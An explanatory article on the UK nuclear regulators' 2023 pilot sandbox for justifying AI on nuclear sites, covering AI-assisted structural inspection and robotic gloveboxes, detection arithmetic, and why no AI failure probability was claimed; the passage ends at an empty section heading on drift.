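# The UK nuclear regulators' pilot sandbox on artificial intelligence (2022–2023) and its findings

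## How the sandbox came about and how it was run

Between January and August 2023, two British regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, ran a pilot regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops with nuclear operators on how to justify using artificial intelligence (AI) on a nuclear site. The participants worked through outline safety cases for two possible systems, one to help inspect plant structures and one to guide robot arms in a glovebox (a sealed box for handling radioactive material). Their main conclusion was that no one could yet defend a stated probability of failure for the AI itself, so an operator has to base the safety argument on the equipment, people and protections around it. ONR and the Environment Agency published the findings in November 2023 in the project's final report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation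 and Technology)*. They cautioned that the findings covered two applications and carried no formal regulatory weight.

In some other sectors, a "sandbox" is a live trial under relaxed rules, and ONR (2022) at first described its own plans in much the same way, as a chance to test solutions "without the pressures of the usual rules applying". By the time the project was funded, ONR had defined the sandbox more narrowly, as regulators and industry working together "in a non-regulatory environment" on how a proposal could progress to deployment. The participants worked together using documents and a shared electronic board, and did not run any live trials, under relaxed rules or otherwise.

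### Judging a new technology by goals

ONR regulates safety and security at nuclear sites in Great Britain. The Environment Agency protects the environment in England and issues the permits for radioactive substances on nuclear sites there. A licensee is a company that holds a nuclear site licence, while "dutyholder" is a wider term for anyone with legal duties for nuclear safety, security or the environment.

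Most UK nuclear regulation is goal-setting. The law sets what an operator must achieve, and the operator chooses how to achieve it. The operator must then show that this choice is good enough in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. A common way to structure a safety case is claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). For example, a claim might be that a glovebox will survive a blow from the robot arm inside it. The evidence might be a measurement of the arm's greatest force and a test of the box, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim.

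Risks to people must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator keeps adding protection until the money, time or trouble the next measure would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The counterpart in environmental regulation is "best available techniques" (BAT). Under both standards, an operator who wants to use AI has to compare it with the other ways of doing the job and show why it should be chosen.

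Inspectors rarely work all this out from first principles. For a weld or a pump, they use established standards and methods, known as relevant good practice, as a benchmark, and an operator who has followed them has done most of what is needed. For AI there was only "limited relevant good practice", according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). No rule forbade AI, but operators had no settled benchmark for how much evidence would be enough.

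Midway through the pilot, an expert panel considered this goal-setting approach and concluded that it was a good framework for regulating innovation, according to ONR's *Expert panel sessions explore use of AI in nuclear sector*. That seems right in that an operator can propose using AI without waiting for a new law. But this freedom is of little use to engineers who cannot tell what to submit, and the sandbox was meant to address that problem.

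### From expert panel to grant

The idea for the sandbox came from a panel that ONR convened in March 2022 with the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus, a government-funded initiative led by the National Nuclear Laboratory. The members came from the nuclear industry, fusion, medicine and healthcare, national laboratories and universities. More than half of the attendees said the session had changed their view on regulating AI, according to ONR's *Expert panel* (2022). The panel also decided that looking at particular applications that would be challenging to regulate would be more useful than discussing AI in general.

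Members prepared examples for a second meeting, in July 2022 at the Culham Science Centre near Oxford. According to ONR, those represented included EDF Energy, which runs Britain's working nuclear power stations; Sellafield Ltd, which runs the large nuclear site in Cumbria; and Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor. The UK Atomic Energy Authority and the universities of Bristol, Manchester and Oxford also sent representatives. The panel discussed and scored the examples, grouped similar ones and picked two, which licensees and others then developed into problem statements.

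The panel deliberately looked for difficult cases, so the pilot's findings lean towards them. An AI tool for drafting routine paperwork, for example, would probably have raised few of the same questions.

The money came from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government scheme that pays regulators and local authorities to try out new ways of regulating. Its third round was worth £12 million and offered grants of up to £1 million; the government's notice, *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)*, records 44 applications. Twenty-four won. In November 2022 the business department awarded ONR and the Environment Agency £170,950, about 1.4% of the round. The judges liked the "clear project plan and work packages", as ONR reported at the time. (The government broke up the business department a few months later, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over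 the fund, which is how its name got into the title of the final report.)

The Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum, through which the nuclear industry funds research on control systems, supplemented the grant with money to hire Adelard, a consultancy within NCC Group that specialises in safety cases. Adelard had written a study of the impact of AI on nuclear regulation in 2021, which ONR later cited in a funding proposal. Its job in the pilot was to produce parts of the mock cases from the industry's side and to facilitate the discussions.

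All of this had to fit into eight months from the start of January. ONR and the Environment Agency called the timescale "very tight" and said industry funding was key to meeting it.

### Why the first plan did not survive

The regulators originally planned three consecutive workshops. They modelled these on generic design assessment, the process in which they examine a new reactor design before anyone builds it. In this lighter version, they would go through the operators' cases in increasing detail, building the structure of claims and arguments first and then the evidence.

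The expert panel's third meeting, in December 2022, helped the regulators see a flaw in their plan. Because the plan left the detail until last, a claim that no available evidence could support might get through two workshops and fail in the third, too late to do anything about it. The regulators therefore borrowed two ideas from software project management. "Agile" methods work in short rounds with a review after each, and "shift-left" means moving the tests towards the start of the timeline. The new plan opened with a "sprint" workshop on each case as a whole, to find the hardest parts quickly, and spent the remaining sessions, the "deep dives", on those parts.

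They also compared their method with that of the Civil Aviation Authority, which had been running sandboxes for three years on a build, test and learn cycle. Both agreed that their approaches were similar. The aviation regulator's main advice was to be prepared for applications to fail, because in its experience many did. But it had also found that a sandbox quickly revealed an idea's problems and benefits, provided people shared their views openly.

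That advice applies only partly to the nuclear pilot. No operator had submitted anything, so nothing could fail in the way an aviation trial can. The nearest equivalent was that participants asked, for every deep-dive topic, whether it would prevent deployment under the current regime or whether an operator could probably find enough evidence.

### The steps

Each application began as a plain problem statement. The regulators published an example about plant data, which has one sentence each on what to explore, why it would be beneficial, why it is difficult at the moment, and why a workshop would help. During the sprint, the participants rewrote the statements for both applications because they found the inspection statement too broad and the glovebox statement too loosely defined and too simple to be worth the effort.

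Licensees and contractors then sketched a mock case before the sprint to give participants something to challenge. One sprint session covered both applications, and most participants worked on each. They challenged the problem statement first. Adelard then presented its outline, and the group filled a shared map with notes in four columns, for key evidence, challenges, benefits and other comments. In the notes, one participant asked "Is there a safe state", meaning a condition the system could enter after a fault without causing harm. Another asked whether there were suitable waste routes for disposing of the AI system.

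The participants chose four topics from the map for each application, and Adelard wrote more detailed pieces of mock case for them. People with experience of the particular application took part in the deep dives. For each topic, participants addressed the show-stopper question and discussed what the key claims, arguments and evidence would be, which existing benchmarks might help, and what further work the sector and its regulators could do. Every session ended with a short review of how it had gone. Up to 60 people came to a closing event to hear the first conclusions, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot*. The regulators then wrote their report for the fund.

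Who attended each workshop is only partly on record. ONR and the Environment Agency thank 25 organisations and programmes, including EDF Energy, Sellafield Limited and Rolls Royce, but do not say which workshops each attended. A progress update from ONR adds only that UK nuclear licensees and a support contractor attended the sprint. This matters because many of the findings take the form "the group considered", and a reader cannot tell whether an inspector, an operator or an academic made a given judgement, or whether anyone disagreed.

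### Adelard's argument

At the top of Adelard's mock case stands the claim that any operator would want to make: the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. No test shows that directly. So Adelard swapped it for something that an operator can check, namely that the system meets its requirements. The swap is fair only if meeting the requirements really would make the system acceptable, and that in turn needs requirements that are good enough in the first place. Adelard then split "meets its requirements" by time. An operator following the argument down ends up with three things to show:

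1. The requirements for safety, security and environmental impact are sufficiently defined.
2. The system meets them initially.
3. The system will meet them in the future.

The same three lines could be written about a crane, but each is harder to establish for AI. For a crane, the third is largely a matter of maintenance. A trained model can change because someone retrains it, or it can stay the same while the lighting, sensors or plant drift away from the conditions in its training data. The first line is also harder than it looks. Engineers often use machine learning for tasks they cannot write down as rules, and it is not obvious what a complete set of requirements for such a task would look like. If the requirements leave something out, a system can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

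Below this level Adelard took what it called an AI-centric approach. It listed the properties of the AI component that could affect the performance of the whole system, including the operators and the surroundings, and then built arguments that each effect was under control. This kept the eight-month project focused on the AI and avoided the need for a full nuclear safety case. However, it also meant that the deep dives covered only fragments of the argument. The participants could judge whether a particular fragment looked supportable, but not show that the fragments together made a sound case.

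Adelard drafted the mock cases with industry money and also facilitated the discussions that challenged them. The regulators thought this worked well and that having a contractor on the industry side helped give everyone a joint purpose. Combining the two roles is probably fine in an exercise that leads to no decision, but it would be better to give them to different organisations for anything closer to a real assessment.

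### What they learned about running one

Groups of around 15 people had the most productive discussions. ONR and the Environment Agency stressed the importance of including specialists in the technology and in the application, safety-case experts, licensees, and inspectors from both regulators, who could deal with matters of shared interest in one conversation. Meeting in person helped, because remote attendees found it harder to join in. The electronic board partly made up for this, since several people could type into it at once.

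Much depended on the facilitators, who had to keep people on the subject and draw out differing views. The regulators noticed that a well-timed challenge made a session more creative. They held separate early meetings for industry and for regulators so that people could air their first views and worries more freely. An engineer, for example, may not want to admit in front of an inspector that they don't know how to test an AI system.

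The regulators' most repeated lesson is that discussing concrete applications gets to the crux of the problem faster than discussing AI in the abstract, as the panel had guessed in March 2022. The mock cases also helped with this, because attendees could read them beforehand and arrive with objections.

These are the organisers' impressions from a single run. They did not run the sandbox with a group of 30, or without the mock case, for comparison. The regulators also did not claim that their approach would work elsewhere. The nuclear sector has few licensees, relatively high compliance and flexible rules, and they thought one approach was unlikely to suit all regulators.

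### Keeping the talks apart from licensing

A regulator that helps an operator think through a case may later have to judge a real one. ONR and the Environment Agency dealt with this mainly by considering only hypothetical systems, so that nothing under discussion could be licensed. Industry and its contractor drafted the cases, and the regulators published what they had learned, which reduced the advantage that participating companies gained over others. In a statement published by ONR, Jake Surman of the Environment Agency said the design let them work with industry "whilst maintaining our regulatory independence".

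This deals with the formal problem better than the informal one. Serving inspectors took part, and the sector is small enough that the same people may well meet again over a real application. A licensee will remember what an inspector seemed comfortable with, despite the disclaimer. The final report does not include a rule on whether someone who worked on a mock case may later assess a real one.

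### How well did it work?

The regulators judged the pilot a success and cited "very positive feedback from stakeholders". They monitored it by tracking delivery against a project plan and holding a lessons-learned discussion at the end of each session, and ONR intended to survey its stakeholders about the long-term impact. The first two methods can show that the workshops happened and that participants found them worthwhile, which is a real result for a format that, as far as the organisers knew, no nuclear regulator had tried before. But the final report gives no figures for the feedback. The closest it comes to a count is the "more than half" who changed their minds in March 2022, before the pilot existed.

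Some of the pilot's objectives were more ambitious than this. One was to reduce the cost and time of entry for innovation, and no one can say whether the pilot did so until a licensee has taken a comparable AI system through the real process. Another was to test technology in a controlled environment, but the pilot tested none, unless the sandbox method itself counts as technology. In the pilot's favour, ONR valued the format enough to use it again for AI, and reported on a second sandbox in ONR (2026).

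*Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3* (2025), an interim report by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), is an independent evaluation of the fund's third round, including the nuclear pilot. Researchers interviewed the leads of all nine eight-month projects at the start and the end, and drew on their monthly progress forms and final reports. They pooled the answers and removed the names. One project lead said that a sandbox "should be sharp and short". This seems to support the nuclear timetable, but the comment may have come from another project, since at least one other was running a sandbox. The report also describes an unnamed project that put the UK in a leading role on international principles for a new technology, which could be ONR's project or the medicines regulator's project on AI in clinical decisions.

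Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025), in *Evaluation of the Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Round 3)*, found strong evidence that the round's grants had made regulators more willing and able to support innovation. The change mostly stayed within the project teams, with few signs of it spreading through the wider organisations. They also warn that their findings may lean towards the programme's internal perspective, because they spoke to few outsiders. They reached businesses and other beneficiaries mainly through case studies, and the four short projects in DSIT's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation* (2024) include a construction-safety sandbox and an allergen-labelling tool but not the ONR pilot. For the nuclear workshops, then, the evaluators heard from the people who ran them but published no account from the operators who attended.

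## AI in the inspection of plant structures

A structural integrity claim is a claim in a safety case that a vessel, pipe or other structure will not fail. How much proof it needs depends on the consequences of failure. If a chemical tank stands inside a second containment, operators can find a leak and recover from it, so ordinary industrial standards may be enough. If a reactor pressure vessel burst, there might be nothing left to limit the release, so the operator has to argue that a burst is too unlikely to plan for. ONR accepts such arguments reluctantly. Its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), says that no operator can plausibly claim a rate of gross failure much below one in 10 million to one in 100 million per vessel per year.

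Nobody can confirm a rate like that by counting failures, so the case has to rest on engineering evidence, much of it from inspection. Engineers calculate the smallest crack that would break the structure and compare it with the smallest crack an inspection can reliably find. For the most critical parts, ONR looks for the first to be more than twice the size of the second at the end of the structure's life.

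Later inspections check that the plant is still in the condition the safety case assumes and is ageing no faster than expected. They also look for problems the safety case has missed. ONR generally wants some of this search to be speculative, because people first found many degradation mechanisms simply by looking. An AI that decides what to skip is therefore harder to defend than one that suggests where to look. A model trained on known defects could easily steer inspectors away from places where nobody has seen one yet.

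### The revised problem statement

The expert panel originally wrote, in July 2022, that the AI would "derive information from plant" to support structural integrity claims. ONR reported hopes that this would help with digital twins (computer models that engineers keep matched to a real structure) and with estimating the probability that a structure will last. The sandbox participants moved both topics to a separate workshop.

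The AI system had to support only one claim, that inspection finds defects early enough. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, currently detect around 90% of defects, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's revised statement. The AI could act as an "advisor" that recommends what to inspect, or as a "supervisor" that decides what goes uninspected. The hope was that some inspection programmes are more cautious than necessary, and that cutting them back could free inspectors for other work or spare them a radiation dose, while the overall risk might still be ALARP.

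The problem statement uses "supervisor" for a system that makes decisions nobody checks. This is confusing because the regulators' conclusions use "supervisory" for an AI whose decisions a human checks. By the definition in the conclusions, the system in the problem statement is closer to an autonomous one.

The problem statement also doesn't give a defect size for the 90% figure, which means little without one because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. The second sandbox had a tighter target for weld radiographs, 90% detection of defects that need action, with 95% confidence. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes this target as the current industry standard.

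### Four workflows

The participants drew four ways of getting from an inspection to a decision:

1. **No AI.** People inspect by hand and write a report, automatic equipment collects its own results, and a panel of experts considers both and decides.
2. **AI as an input.** The process stays the same, but a machine-learning system also reads the inspection report and gives the panel its own interpretation.
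3. **AI bypassing the panel.** The system takes the results of automatic inspection and makes separate decisions, which people can review.
4. **Continuous AI decisions.** Sensors monitor the structure all the time, and the system acts on the data without review.

The group assumed that for now an AI would work offline, meaning that its output could affect the plant only if a person acted on it. Human experts would stay in charge of highly significant decisions. One suggestion was to have a panel member represent the AI system in discussions. That person could presumably explain what data the system had used and where it tends to go wrong.

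### What the arrangement does to detection

Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 1,000 defects, and that the human inspector and the AI each find 90% of them. If both examine everything independently and the operator follows up whatever either one finds, a defect goes undetected only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so together they find about 990.

If the AI inspects first and the human inspector sees only the places it marks as suspicious, a defect is acted on only when both detect it. If each independently detects 90% of defects, together they find about 810 out of 1,000 and miss 190. They would miss only about 10 if both checked everything and a defect flagged by either was acted on.

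Both figures optimistically assume that the human and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Both may miss a crack at an awkward angle because its signal is faint, and a model trained on human labels may have learned human blind spots. Writing about repeat inspections in general, Wintle, Sanderson and Schneider (2002) warned in *Industrial Member Report Summary 750/2002* that the assumptions behind simple detection statistics often fail in practice. The table shows the effect of overlapping mistakes.

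| Of the 100 defects the human misses, the AI also misses | Found with AI as second reader | Found with AI as filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 990 | 810 |
| 50 | 950 | 850 |
| 100 (identical errors) | 900 | 900 |

As the AI and the human miss more of the same defects, the AI adds fewer detections as a second reader and causes fewer missed defects as a filter. But with the filter, the human never finds more than the 900 defects they would have found alone. To claim that the filter improves detection, the operator would have to show that inspectors do better when they have less to look at, or that they use the time saved to find more defects elsewhere.

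The second workflow is also less independent than it looks, because the AI reads the inspection report. If the inspector missed a crack and the report contains only the inspector's conclusions, the AI can't find it. The AI can also influence the human. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European nuclear inspection network, covers four uses close to the sandbox's workflows. In the first, an AI screens a human's finished analysis, and ENIQ warned that even then the AI's results could bias the human. It concluded that operators need to qualify the model (formally demonstrate that it can do its job) however they use it. When the AI acts as a filter, ENIQ considers the model responsible for every area it leaves unmarked.

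ENIQ published this guidance a year and a half before the pilot began, and ONR's guide for inspectors already treats ENIQ's general method as the best suited to high-reliability inspection. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now lists the machine-learning guidance too. Operators therefore had more of a benchmark for inspection than the regulators implied when they remarked that good practice was limited. The models have also improved. By June 2025, machine-learning systems were nearly able to pass the performance tests for ultrasonic inspection of reactor vessel heads, according to Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), who also warned of a possible shortage of certified analysts.

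A model can pass a test like that and still be the wrong choice for a particular job. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a classifier on 246 weld radiographs. The classifier passed 9 of the 169 defective welds as sound, including 2 of the 64 cracked ones. The paper compares the expected cost of manual review, full automation and a hybrid in which an inspector sees only the welds that the classifier marks as having one of the two most serious defects. Its example assumes that an inspector costs £350 per film and never makes a mistake. With these inputs, leaving a cracked weld to the classifier adds roughly £2,000 in expected failure costs, while leaving a sound weld to it adds less than £100 in needless repairs. The best option depends on how many welds are bad and on the cost of a failure, which averages about £100,000 in the example.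 A failure in a reactor vessel would cost far more, which would make the case for keeping the inspector much stronger.

### Phasing in the AI

Participants in the first deep dive discussed how to introduce such a system gradually. They proposed starting it in an advisory role, on equipment with no safety, security or environmental significance, and giving it more authority as experience built up. Operators could run it in parallel with a static model, a simple benchmark or a different kind of AI, and compare the results. The group thought it might still be hard to tell when the AI had failed, because both the system and its surroundings are uncertain.

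Three factors should govern the pace:

- **Authority.** The AI may inform a decision, make decisions that a human checks, or decide and act unchecked.
- **Significance.** Some failures would have far worse safety or environmental consequences than others.
- **Continuous learning.** A static model stays as it was when the operator tested it, while a model that learns in service does not.

In their conclusions, ONR and the Environment Agency added the complexity of the application to the factors. They did not say how to weigh the factors against each other, or how much good experience would justify the next step. An operator could use the factors to see that an unchecked, self-learning system on a reactor vessel should come last, but not to decide whether, say, two years of advisory use is enough.

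The group also considered what happens when an operator moves an existing model to a new phase of operation. In the deep dive, the rule is that people should assume the old training data "will not provide the whole picture". The conclusions set a stricter rule, that the old data should count as inadequate "unless demonstrated otherwise", so the operator has to prove that it is adequate. If a model was trained on thin pipework, for example, its training data may not include the echoes that a thick vessel wall returns.

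This rule conflicts with the aim of phased deployment, which starts with unimportant equipment to gain confidence for important equipment. If the move makes the training data suspect, much of that confidence may not carry over. Some should, because staff who have used the system for a year know how to read its output and how it tends to fail, even if the operator has to retrain and retest the model. The second sandbox took a similar view, that an AI needs validating again for a new use but that general lessons can speed up the work.

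### Retraining and configuration control

The participants said a model's output could become less valid over time for reasons including ageing equipment, changes in how digital hardware rounds numbers, and shifts in an organisation's culture, including its view of which defects, such as those in graphite, are tolerable. A model trained on decisions made under an older, more relaxed view would keep reproducing those decisions.

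Retraining a model on new data with a different level of noise can make its output worse, although some natural variation can make it more robust. The group wanted operators to write down their assumptions, set rules for how the system learns and calibrate its output against a benchmark, as long as the benchmark remained valid. In their conclusions, the regulators added that benchmarking should cover the extremes of the system's operating conditions. The group also wanted non-AI safeguards to detect failed cameras or lighting, because it would be difficult to train the AI to notice these failures.

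ENIQ proposes that the operator freeze the qualified model and use only that one, while a second copy learns from new inspection data in the background. Nobody may rely on the copy's results until it has been qualified as the next version. ENIQ also suggests monitoring the rate of false alarms. Sound metal is far more common than defective metal, so a model that is becoming unreliable will probably start raising false alarms before anyone notices a missed crack.

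Voting was another of the group's options. In a "two out of four" system, for example, four channels examine the same data and any two can trigger action. If four models each found 90% of defects independently, at least two would find about 996 of every 1,000 defects. But models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. Using several different streams of data, which the group also suggested, would do more to reduce these shared mistakes.

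None of these measures gives an operator a precise figure for the uncertainty, and the group thought that finding one might be impossible. This is a problem for a safety case, where engineers deliberately err on the pessimistic side and need to know by how much. The participants considered using AI only for best estimates, which are the most likely values with no pessimism added. They thought this might help with running the plant but would add little to the safety case.

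### Distrusting the AI, and overruling it

The group based its deep dive on competence on the duly authorised person, whom a licensee formally appoints to control operations that may affect safety. This person would need to understand the AI system well enough to interpret its output and, if necessary, overrule it. Designers would need software skills as well as knowledge of the application. The group pointed to NUREG-0711, the US nuclear regulator's review model for human factors engineering, as an approach to building confidence in complex technology.

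The participants wanted to start with a "spirit of distrust", in which users challenge the AI, but they also expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. These conflict because, as the group noted, people tend to trust technology, and an engineer who has to justify every disagreement in writing will probably disagree less often. The human check would formally remain, but its errors would increasingly match the AI's, as in the bottom row of the table above.

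The group did not resolve this. One way to ease it would be to let inspectors examine anything the AI has cleared without giving a reason, but require them to explain why they want to skip anything it has flagged. The worst result of an unnecessary examination is wasted time and perhaps some extra radiation dose.

### The plant-data workshop

A separate workshop covered the more ambitious half of the original idea. It brought together operators, suppliers, research organisations, ONR and the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. Industry chose the topics. Participants discussed using language processing to search technical records, and using AI to produce either high-confidence figures for safety claims or best estimates for probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the chances of different accidents. The main question was whether machine learning could help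 quantify the uncertainty in predicting how important structures degrade.

ONR said that its guidance encourages a deterministic approach for structures that need higher reliability, which means showing with cautious assumptions that the structure will hold instead of calculating the odds that it won't. The group then distinguished three grades of safety significance:

| Safety significance | Possible use of machine learning |
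|---|---|
| Low | Inform automated processes and try out concepts safely |
| Higher | Optimise safety margins, if the operator treats uncertainty conservatively |
| Highest | Offer insight from component data and into how cautious existing margins are |

The middle grade is hard to apply because an operator needs at least an upper limit on uncertainty to treat it conservatively. The deep-dive group had doubted that anyone could say how conservative an AI's output was.

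ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case for the highest grade. Its guide for inspectors helps explain why. Such structures rarely fail, so there is little failure data to learn from. ONR also wants high-reliability inspection to rest on well-understood physics, such as ultrasound reflecting off the face of a crack, whereas ENIQ expects the case for a machine-learning system to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. Better models may reduce this difference, but higher test scores alone would not remove it.

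Machine learning could still provide a supporting argument. ONR tells its inspectors to judge each argument in a safety case separately and to look for anything that could undermine several at once. If the AI-based argument and the main one depended on the same ultrasonic scans, for example, errors in them could undermine both.

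## AI in a robotic glovebox, and why no failure probability could be claimed

The glovebox discussions concentrated on what happens when the AI is wrong, because a robot arm can do damage within a second of a bad decision. With an inspection AI, by contrast, people can check the output before it affects the plant.

Technicians normally work through thick gloves built into the wall of a glovebox. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the gloves limit their access and that a pierced glove can expose them to the contents. Waste may contain sharp objects or be more radioactive than expected. Engineers can feed a robot into an existing box, often inside a protective sleeve, or build a new box with the robot inside. Either way, radiation gradually damages the robot.

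In the pilot's scenario, technicians process a highly radioactive material by hand. The main hazards are harm to the technician and a leak, which could also create a lot of radioactive waste. Participants studied two ways of using AI. In the force-feedback mode, a person operates the arms remotely and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the autonomous mode, the AI does the task while a person supervises remotely. (The problem statement calls the force-feedback mode "supervisory", but here it is the AI that supervises the human.)

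Participants hoped that a robot would reduce radiation doses, work around the clock and create less waste, because nobody would need disposable protective clothing. The UK Atomic Energy Authority later presented work on a safety case for a "first of a kind" autonomous glovebox (UKAEA, 2024).

### Why the group refused to give a number

A numerical claim is a stated probability that a component will fail, such as once in every 100 times it is needed. Nuclear risk assessment normally depends on such figures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how analysts model the ways equipment can fail and quantify the probability of each.

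The participants did not think anyone could yet give a failure probability for an AI component. Earlier attempts to assign AI a safety integrity level, a standard band of reliability, had also failed. The participants worried that a number could "drive the wrong behaviours", although ONR and the Environment Agency do not say which behaviours. A design team might, for example, treat a good figure for the AI as a reason to spend less on the glovebox.

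For conventional software, a UK nuclear operator offers evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed good practice throughout, and evidence from independent specialists who examine the finished product. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why both are weaker for AI. Developers can't trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model, and correcting one error may create others elsewhere. Independent specialists can do little except test the model from outside, and a model that handles two similar images correctly may still fail on one in between.

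If a system passes 299 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. Running that many tests on a glovebox robot may be feasible, but the calculation works only if the tests match the real job, including how often difficult situations arise. A robot that has handled 299 tidy, well-lit containers may still fail on a torn bag of mixed waste. Retraining the model also means starting the count again.

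For the same reason, a performance target like the ones in ONR's second sandbox is not a probability of failure in service. The confidence scores that some models attach to their answers are not failure probabilities either, and Adelard says operators should not use them in reliability calculations.

### Assuming that the AI fails

ONR and the Environment Agency advise operators to assume that the AI component fails, with a probability of 1, wherever its failure or unintended effects could have significant consequences. This advice is meant to apply until there is a way to assess the uncertainty in AI.

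Suppose that once a year an operator moves an arm in a way that would strike the wall of the box. The force feedback should prevent the blow, but if it fails, the wall has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving way. Multiplying the yearly rate of such movements by the two failure probabilities gives the expected frequency of a breach, provided that the AI and the wall fail independently.

| Assumed failure probability of the AI | Failure probability of the wall | Failure probability of an added barrier | Expected breaches |
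|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | No added barrier | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1 | 0.001 | No added barrier | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 years |

The AI is the same in all three rows. Once the operator stops taking credit for it, other barriers have to supply the missing factor of 100. A mechanical stop that fails once in 100 times would be enough, and so would a wall that fails once in 100,000 blows.

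The autonomous mode is harder to analyse because the AI can cause dangerous movements as well as fail to prevent them. If a faulty model drove the arm into the wall once a week, the same wall would give way about once every 19 years. Assuming a failure probability of 1 is therefore not enough, because the operator also has to consider what the AI does when it fails, and how often. This supports the regulators' advice to analyse the hazards of each mode separately.

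### What the rule costs

The rule protects against misplaced confidence. If the AI is 100 times less reliable than its developers thought, a design that never relied on it is still safe.

The drawback is that a good AI gets no more credit than a bad one. If force feedback prevents 99 of every 100 collisions, it makes the work safer, but the calculated risk stays the same. The rule still allows operators to install it, but the cost would be harder to justify, and some might leave out a useful safeguard.

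The rule also makes it difficult to compare a robot with manual work. Suppose working by hand gives a team 10 units of radiation dose a year, and each AI failure exposes someone to 2 units while they recover the robot. Automation then reduces the total dose if the AI fails fewer than five times a year. The operator therefore needs to estimate how often the AI will fail. Assuming it fails at every task would make the robot look worse than manual work even if it rarely failed.

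Adelard lists three arguments an operator could make for using AI: the system can tolerate the AI's failures, other components or people stop those failures from causing harm, and the AI reduces bigger risks than it creates. An operator can make either of the first two while assuming that the AI always fails. But the operator needs at least a rough failure rate to argue that the AI reduces risk overall.

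It is probably best to assume failure when deciding how strong the barriers must be, and to use a range of realistic failure rates when comparing AI with manual work. The regulators don't draw this distinction, although they limit the rule to cases with significant consequences.

### Could operating history provide a number?

The same group suggested that operating history might support "lower reliability claims", because a given type of robot may already have run for many hours in industry. That history would belong to the whole robot and count only towards production excellence, so the suggestion need not conflict with the refusal to give a number. A good factory record is fairly strong evidence about a gearbox, but much weaker evidence about how a vision model will cope with unfamiliar waste.

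ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the earlier study by Adelard, describes conservative Bayesian inference, a more formal way to use such a record. An engineer starts with a partial belief about the failure probability, for example 90% confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after updating on the new data.

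Suppose the engineer wants to claim that the robot fails less than once in 100 tasks, and it completes 300 representative tasks without failing. The most pessimistic distribution puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% at 1 in 100, just too high for the claim to be true. A robot with the lower failure rate has a 74.1% chance of completing all 300 tasks, compared with 4.9% for the other. The engineer's confidence in the claim becomes:

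(0.9 × 0.741) ÷ (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 99.3%

An engineer who started with 10% confidence would reach about 63% with the same record. The result depends heavily on the starting belief, which for conventional software comes largely from evidence about how developers built it, and that evidence is weak for AI. The method could still help with modest claims, but it doesn't solve the problem that led the group not to claim a failure probability.

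### Protection around the arm

The group's main engineering proposal for autonomous operation was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment that can withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. The AI could then drive the arm into the wall without causing a leak. Designers could also use a weaker arm or prevent it from hitting the wall. They would have to allow for tools, because a sharp one concentrates the arm's force on a point.

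A strong wall does not prevent hazards inside the box. One participant asked whether a robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. To prevent either, designers would have to limit what the robot can handle and do.

The group also suggested breaking each task into small movements and having a system without AI confirm them one at a time. For instance, a conventional program could reject any movement that is too fast or ends too close to the wall, but it could not easily tell whether the arm had picked up the right object.

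*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which an independent safety function supervises robot software that nobody can fully verify, such as image processing and path planning. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that systematically explores what a program can do, to show that the safety function met its formal requirements. The approach works only where engineers can state the safety properties explicitly. The researchers think this is often possible in nuclear work, because operations are tightly constrained.

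Monitoring could reveal problems that develop slowly. A rise in dust or radioactive waste might show that the robot was working badly even though every movement passed its check. The regulators recommend diverse monitors, which work differently from the AI and so are less likely to make the same mistakes. These could be conventional instruments, a different AI or a digital twin, but some would be difficult to add to an existing glovebox.

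Another suggestion was to check the robot's output instead of the process that produced it. This could work for a sealed waste container that someone can inspect before it leaves. It wouldn't help if the robot had already damaged the glovebox while filling the container.

### Stopping, and handing over to a person

ONR and the Environment Agency want the system to enter a safe state automatically and indicate the fault clearly if the AI fails. The operator should then have enough time to decide whether to reassess the situation, recover the system or carry out maintenance.

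The right safe state depends on what the robot is doing. An arm can usually stop where it is, but it may drop a container if it loses power while holding one. The regulators mention a slow mode as another possibility. In a state that really is safe, the operator can take an hour to decide what to do. The design has not provided enough time if something is slipping from the gripper, because the operator may then have only seconds.

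The group thought people should need to operate the system only when the AI fails. Operators could then be out of practice when they have to take over in an unusual situation. The regulators list loss of skills among the unintended consequences to analyse, and Adelard says operators need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Regular sessions of remote manual control could keep them in practice without putting their hands back in the gloves.

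### Drift, and why to lock the algorithm

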